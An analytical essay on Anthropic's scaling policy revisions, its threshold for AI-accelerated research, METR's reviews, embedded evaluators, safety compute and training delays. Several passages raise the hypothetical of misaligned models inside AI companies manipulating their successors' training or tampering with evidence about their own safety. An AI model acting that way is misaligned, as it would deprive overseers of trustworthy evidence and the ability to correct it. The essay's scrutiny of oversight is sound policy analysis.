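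Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old arrangement as a binary trigger and quotes a board member who preferred to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The company made its usual argument that careless rivals would set the pace if it stopped alone, but conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

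Version 3 also has no entry-level threshold. A different threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, addresses the worry behind the old one. It covers models that are used inside AI companies and might manipulate how their successors are trained, or the evidence about whether those successors are safe. So Anthropic still has to explain the danger in writing, but it no longer promises to stop if it can't contain the danger. Without the lower threshold, a company also gets no formal signal that it is approaching the higher one. By July Anthropic itself was writing that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

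### The July 2026 test

In version 3.0, the threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers couldn't tell whether that meant twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant twice the progress, which is a much higher threshold. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 changed other parts of the policy later that spring.

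Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, is the current test. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of two things has happened. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and for that two conditions must hold:

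- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. An extended rate is one that covers at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

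The first condition amounts to

pace now ≥ 2 × (expected pace without AI's help, or fastest past pace without it, whichever is larger)

In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient. That takes three threefold improvements in a year instead of one, so the part of progress that depends on researchers has to move three times as fast.

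In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that AI doesn't meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose good ideas are running out so quickly that progress would have halved without AI, and AI restores it to exactly its old pace. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the actual pace is unchanged. Anthropic excluded this case because such a trend might just continue, and it wants the threshold to mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, something it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

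The test for acceleration is a sensible way to look for a runaway loop, but a laboratory could hand nearly all its research to AI without meeting it, as long as its models improved no faster than before. The other test would apply only once AI could replace all the researchers, and people could have lost track of the work well before then.

### What crossing the threshold requires

Anthropic says that at this threshold it will complete ambitious computer security projects, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, test Claude's alignment systematically, and get better at finding holes in its own safeguards. Most of this doesn't depend on anyone declaring the threshold crossed. For example, Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. A separate roadmap gives the detailed targets, which the company calls public goals, "not hard commitments".

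The firmest new duty is outside review. At least one independent reviewer must see a Risk Report with only the legally required redactions if the report covers a model past the threshold and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and nobody doing the review may have close personal ties to its staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, must approve the reviewer. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions hide anything important.

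Crossing the threshold can also require Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

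Neither commitment covers the situation the company's leaders describe most often, a close race in which someone is careless. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold and two rivals were three months behind, one with excellent safeguards and one with poor ones, the first commitment wouldn't apply because Anthropic wouldn't be far enough ahead, and the second wouldn't apply because of the careless rival. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and since version 3.1 the policy has stated that it is free to do so. Anthropic could always choose to pause, and the 2023 pledge was worth more because it took away the option not to.

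If Anthropic's main justification for going ahead is that other companies' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide together.

The recommendations for the industry go further. At this threshold, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a hostile state couldn't steal or misuse its models, and that even its own chief executive couldn't misuse them. It should also consider that AI systems may have tampered with the evidence about their own safety, since by then they may be doing much of the analysis. Anthropic aims to advance these standards but doesn't promise to meet them alone.

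### February: a sound conclusion, poorly supported

Under version 3, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in AI or any other field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

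Besides objecting to the staff survey, METR found a mistake in Anthropic's summary of it. One employee had left a question unanswered, and Anthropic counted the blank as a no, which matters in a survey METR already thought too small. The larger problem was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR thought such a speedup could also contribute to the danger.

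METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed with Anthropic because of evidence from after the release of Opus 4.6: METR's own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that it had automated an important field. The lack of public reports is useful evidence only for models the public can use, and by the summer Anthropic had a model that it kept inside the company.

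### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, as The Next Web reported. The 30-day gap is the longest the July revision allows. The report disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to ship. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews that assessment. A second review is useful, but Claude's assessments of itself would be suspect under the company's own recommendations once the research threshold has been crossed.

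Anthropic said publicly that this threshold had not been met, because AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two. SiliconANGLE noted that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two.

Because Anthropic had decided that it was below the threshold, its rules didn't require an outside review of the August report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust could have requested one anyway but hadn't, and thinks it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of its wider investigation of the company, and published the result twelve weeks after the report. Awkwardly, the policy lets Anthropic's own judgment about the threshold determine whether an outside review is required, even though that judgment is one of the things that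 most needs checking.

### Has Anthropic crossed it?

In its November review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. The two judgements are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, which models can cross while the risk is still low.

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is dated 26 October. An amended version soon followed, with new text on AI safety, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). That week, Cotra pointed to a statement in the filing that the company "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

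Companies list every risk they can think of in a share-offering document, partly because investors can sue over what it leaves out, so "may" commits Anthropic to very little. Still, less than three months earlier, its public answer had been "not yet". The test only requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. A company that expected to reach double the old pace within weeks would arguably have met that part already, though "may" is weaker than "expect".

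On 6 November, the day after METR published its findings about the pace and its cause, Cotra went further and concluded from them that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

The available estimates are close enough to two that the answer depends on how one measures.

| Estimate of Anthropic's pace | Multiple of the comparison pace | Is it double? |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz on the Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | Left open |
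| An indicator in the private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 | Just short |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 | Just short, but the range includes 2 |
| The same analysis with every developer's models | 1.4 | No |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it | On the line |

Whether Anthropic has doubled its pace depends first on the baseline. Its score on its capability index has lately risen by about 29 points a year, so the pace has doubled if the old rate was 14.5 points or less. METR's main analysis implies an old rate of about 15, just above that threshold. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is. The rules are meant to prevent this by using the fastest extended rate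 as the baseline, whereas METR measured the pace over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If some run of three model generations in that period averaged 17 points a year, the multiple would fall to 1.7. But Anthropic released Claude Code in early 2025, so AI was already helping for part of the period. A baseline without AI's help might be lower, which would raise the multiple.

Cotra's summary of the rule also leaves out the comparison with the pace Anthropic would expect today without AI's help, which could change the conclusion. METR guesses that AI supplies about 80% of the increase, which implies that the pace without AI would still be about 1.2 times the old one. The current pace, at twice the old one, is only about 1.7 times that. Under a literal reading of the rule, METR's best guesses therefore put Anthropic below the threshold. But this reading fits badly with the rule's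 other condition, which requires only that AI's contribution be plausible and substantial. Anthropic may simply have meant the pace that the old trend would predict, and it should clarify which comparison it intended.

The choice of index matters even more. The policy refers to "aggregate capabilities" without naming a measure. Even with a single index, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data don't show which to prefer. All of them concern tasks with clear answers, the kind AI has improved at fastest. An index that gave more weight to choosing research problems would probably show less acceleration.

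Finally, someone has to decide how much certainty is enough. If the true figure were equally likely to be anywhere within 0.3 of the 1.97 in the table, there would be a 45% chance that it was above two. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so it presumably put the chance lower, but the chance can't have been negligible if Anthropic found a figure above two plausible. Version 2.0 would have required the company to show that its models were sufficiently far from the threshold, which it could not have done with these numbers. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that it has been, so the company can estimate 1.97 and conclude that the threshold has not yet been met.

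The older standard suits an early warning better. Declaring the threshold crossed too soon usually leads to an unnecessary outside review, while declaring it too late lets a faster research loop run for some months without any outsider entitled to examine it. A false alarm would have much more serious consequences in the two situations where Anthropic might have to delay its models, when it is clearly ahead or when all its close competitors have stronger safeguards.

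Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, gave the company's most direct reply to METR. In a post that Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". That is probably true, but it doesn't answer Cotra. McCandlish's job includes making judgement calls about how the policy applies, and Anthropic must discuss in each Risk Report whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. The next report is due by mid-February 2027.

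## Does Anthropic's conduct match its warnings?

Anthropic judges for itself whether it has crossed its research threshold, so outsiders have to rely on its record of doing what it says. By early December 2026, that record was fairly good on allowing outside scrutiny and weaker on slowing down. The company had postponed one training run by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day waiting period, shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

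Anthropic's position on the threshold may also have changed. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic said some weeks before the end of November that it meets the threshold. That may be a loose paraphrase of the share-offering filing, in which the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If Constantin's account is accurate, the next Risk Report may need an outside review.

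### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders build AI even though they warn that it is dangerous. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian states, while building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to build carefully, succeed commercially and get AI companies to compete on safety.

Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and in November he explained how it works through recruitment. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a candidate with several job offers picks Anthropic because of it. Amodei then asks the new employee to tell the other companies why. He says that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that candidates may name a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would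 mislead the other companies about what attracts people.

The other half of the argument is that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does, so a careful company that stops alone loses its influence while the others carry on. GovAI identifies this as Anthropic's main justification for rewriting its policy in February, when the company dropped its pledge to pause.

There is some recent evidence that companies copy one another's good practices. When OpenAI's chief scientist published his company's record of pre-training loss in November, Kaplan responded "in kind" with Anthropic's, and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. But OpenAI went first, which fits a footnote in Amodei's essay where he says the race to the top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading.

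### The argument against it

Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade, because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. And if a company in second place can still get others to improve their safety practices, it could get much of the benefit of leading while speeding up the race less.

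A deeper problem is that any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument. Suppose three companies each think they are the most careful. Each reasons that if it stopped, a less careful rival would lead, so it continues, and its progress gives the others a reason not to stop. At most one of them can be right about being the most careful, but all three continue, even if none of them is lying or greedy.

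One company's news can also give another a reason to hurry. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei asked for a legal speed limit, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

*The Voluntary Brake*, a newsletter essay, calls Anthropic's reasoning serious and agrees that frontier AI development can continue after a cautious company leaves. But it treats this as evidence that voluntary commitments can't be the final authority. That seems right for companies and leaders alike, and it limits what Anthropic's reasoning can justify.

 

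Competition can excuse a company for staying at the frontier while it works for rules that bind everyone, as Amodei does, but not for going faster than it must to stay there.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You compares Anthropic's growth with a threefold annual increase at OpenAI. Much of the money pays for serving customers, and Anthropic may have been catching up from a smaller base. Still, it's hard to describe Anthropic as merely keeping pace when its spending is growing faster than its main rival's.

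### Promises and actions

The table compares what Anthropic said it would do, or called on the industry to do, with what it had done by early December 2026.

| Promise or call | What Anthropic had done | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Publish measurements and urge rivals to do the same | Published three sets in September and a loss curve in December | Kept |
| Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | METR began in October, but Anthropic can still require redactions | Partly kept |
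| "Redouble" safety and alignment work | Moved staff to it; the compute figure dates from July | Partly kept |
| Bring people together to discuss self-improving AI and a pause | Announced a plan in June | Unverifiable |
| Slow down or pause if rivals verifiably do so | Nothing yet, because rivals haven't | Pending |
| Slow the improvement of its models | Delayed one training run by at least six weeks | Partly kept |
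| Make each new model wait before it helps build the next | Adopted 14 days, against the 60 to 90 proposed for the law | Partly kept |

Anthropic's conduct matches its warnings most clearly in its published measurements of AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. Huamani quotes Anthropic as saying that companies should "do everything possible" to narrow the gap between what they know and what the public knows. One set of figures narrows that gap only briefly. Anthropic asked other developers to report regularly, so by that standard it should publish a second set, including any figures that make it look worse.

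The June plan for talks is much harder to check. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company intended to convene policymakers, researchers and civil society "in the coming months". Either a private dinner or a formal conference would fit that description. Anthropic could show whether it followed through by publishing who met and what they concluded.

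Anthropic has offered to join a pause, but on a demanding condition. Nolan quotes the company as requiring that several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country agree to stop on the same terms. Anthropic can keep this promise without ever pausing, so it is weak evidence of how the company would behave if a pause became possible.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's promise to place outside evaluators inside the company was more specific.

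Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers have usually seen a model only shortly before its release. By then, a misaligned model could have spent months at work inside the company, where it might try to corrupt its successor. The paper also argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the faults behind the Hugging Face attack, because those faults arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in the paper's conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is sound.

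Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. For Anthropic, that minimum averages $200 million a year, which is a lot for safety testing but only about 0.5% of the roughly $40 billion a year that, by You's figures, it now spends on computing.

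METR came next. Six of its employees now have workspace, company equipment and internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's scaling policy bars people with close personal ties to its staff from the formal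 outside review, which would presumably exclude some METR employees.

But Gyges was writing in September, and METR's behaviour since then is better evidence about its independence than its friendships are. On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold the company said it hadn't. An evaluator eager to please Anthropic could easily have waited or softened its wording.

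The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR could then say so publicly, which would embarrass the company but wouldn't stop a training run. Only a law could give evaluators more power than that, and Amodei's outline does include laws.

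Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It is unclear how that test applies to Accenture, which plans a ten-figure investment alongside Anthropic and also earns money by helping clients adopt AI. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet settled how to fund such evaluators, what they should see or how they should report it.

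METR's two November reports covered how much AI speeds up research and the risks that follow. They don't yet cover all the work Amodei described, which includes reporting incidents and examining how Anthropic trains its models.

### Six per cent of the computing power

Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic also published a figure of about 12%, but EconoTimes describes this as the share used by AI-driven research, so by that description it isn't a higher estimate of safety work.

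Chips are a poor measure of safety effort, because a lot of safety work needs very few of them. In the August study of ten kinds of bad behaviour, each attempt trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip. Securing a network or reading transcripts takes people's time more than computing power. So although 6% looks low for a company that says it has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, a laboratory could report that figure with a third of its researchers working on safety.

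The figure also depends on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow its users' intentions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could classify that work as safety or as commercial development. A single week is a small sample, and one large experiment could change the result noticeably.

The July figure is most useful as a baseline. In September, in a passage quoted by Gyges, Amodei described the evaluators as part of a push to "redouble" safety and alignment efforts. Taken literally and applied to chips, that would mean about 12%. Constantin reports that dozens of technical staff left the core capabilities teams for alignment, security and safeguards in recent months, and that more than 100 others were following at the end of November, including several of the most senior capabilities leads. Anthropic gave something up by moving them, because they could have been making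 the next model stronger. A second compute figure would show whether it had also moved chips to safety work.

Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. If the safety share would rise once rivals agreed to slow down, then competition is keeping it below the level Anthropic would otherwise choose.

### Has Anthropic slowed down?

While METR was measuring Anthropic's acceleration, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Chan and Huamani (2026) contrast the two in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The contrast is fair, but it doesn't show that Anthropic ignored its own advice, because most of the progress METR measured came before the essay.

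The best evidence of a change came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by January. The company used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

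Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Measured against a rival's position, it is. Measured against the acceleration, it is small. Suppose Anthropic improves its models at twice the old pace and makes no progress at all for six weeks of the year. Its average pace for that year is still

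2 × (52 − 6) / 52 ≈ 1.8 times the old one

It would have to pause for 26 weeks to return to the old pace. This calculation overstates the delay's effect, because researchers can keep improving algorithms while they wait for the training run to start.

Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for catching misuse. That probably costs it revenue and protects the public, but it does nothing to slow the feedback loop while staff can use the same models internally. More relevantly, Reuters mentions that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. How much that slowed research depends on how long the delay lasted.

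The 14-day wait is the only one of these steps that both copies a measure Amodei wants in law and directly targets the loop. He calls it an experiment, says the wait may get longer, and argues that even a short delay stops a new model from going straight to work on its successor. The wait has barely had a chance to apply, since if pre-training begins in January and takes three to four months, the model can't start its 14 days before April.

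A 60-day wait seems manageable at least once, even for a company acting alone. If a new model doubles the speed of research, waiting 14 days would set Anthropic back about a week, and waiting 60 days about a month. A month is less than the six-week delay it has already accepted for one training run. But the delay would recur with every generation of models, which is a reason for hesitation.

Anthropic also decides which models "advance the frontier" and which research aims to improve capabilities, so it could shorten the wait in practice without changing the number. Evaluators with access to its systems could check both decisions. None of the steps announced in November lets an outsider block a training run, the power Amodei wants governments to have. Anthropic could voluntarily offer something similar, for example by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over the January run.

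### The share offering

Anthropic's shares began trading in November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. Reuters believes investor pressure is why he adopted 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 he recommends.

Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, so it needs its revenue to grow quickly, and stronger models are the surest way to achieve that. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. It is difficult to promise investors a market that large while telling them the product should improve more slowly.

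So far, though, investors have shown little sign of punishing caution. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, but on the morning of the announcement they rose about 8% to $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react very differently to a delay of six months than to one of six weeks. Anthropic's directors could defend a longer delay because the company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets them weigh a public purpose against profit, but they would still need money to pay for the chips.

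Some observers suspect that the warnings were meant to help sell Anthropic's shares. As Nolan points out, the June report appeared about a week after Anthropic filed confidential paperwork for the offering, and talk of AI that builds itself makes the product sound extraordinarily powerful. But Amodei delayed a model and asked for binding rules less than two weeks after the shares were sold, when warnings meant only to sell them should have faded. This evidence does less to weaken the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that suit itself, since the company would benefit from such rules both before and after the sale.

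### Staff who leave and staff who stay

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September put pressure on Anthropic from the opposite direction. Huamani credits it with starting much of the public argument about AI safety that followed. According to *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter for that month, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

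The same newsletter reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considers current models low-risk. These judgements are compatible because the danger Hubinger has in mind comes from later models. They are also compatible with Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risks very small, if Hubinger doubts that people will make those choices.

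A number like that reasonably horrifies many people, but whether Anthropic should exist depends on what the risk would be without it. If the risk is 11% with Anthropic and would be 12% without it, Hubinger is in the right job. If it would be 10% without Anthropic, he is helping to make things worse. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so two well-informed researchers could agree on the 11% and still disagree about whether to resign.

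In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to resign. Amodei's account of recruitment gives this some support, though he didn't intend it to. If companies change their practices when candidates explain why they turned down a job, they should also pay attention when employees explain why they quit.

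The main reply to Bengio's advice is that the people most likely to follow it are also those most likely to object when something goes wrong. If they all left, Anthropic would have to fill its growing safety teams with people who worried less, and its models would still exist. Coxon may well have achieved more by leaving than by staying another year, but a tenth resignation would attract much less attention than his did. Employees can also object without leaving, as many did by signing the July letter. Staying makes most sense for people who would be hard to replace and who would refuse to carry on if Anthropic reached the point where Amodei says it would stop.
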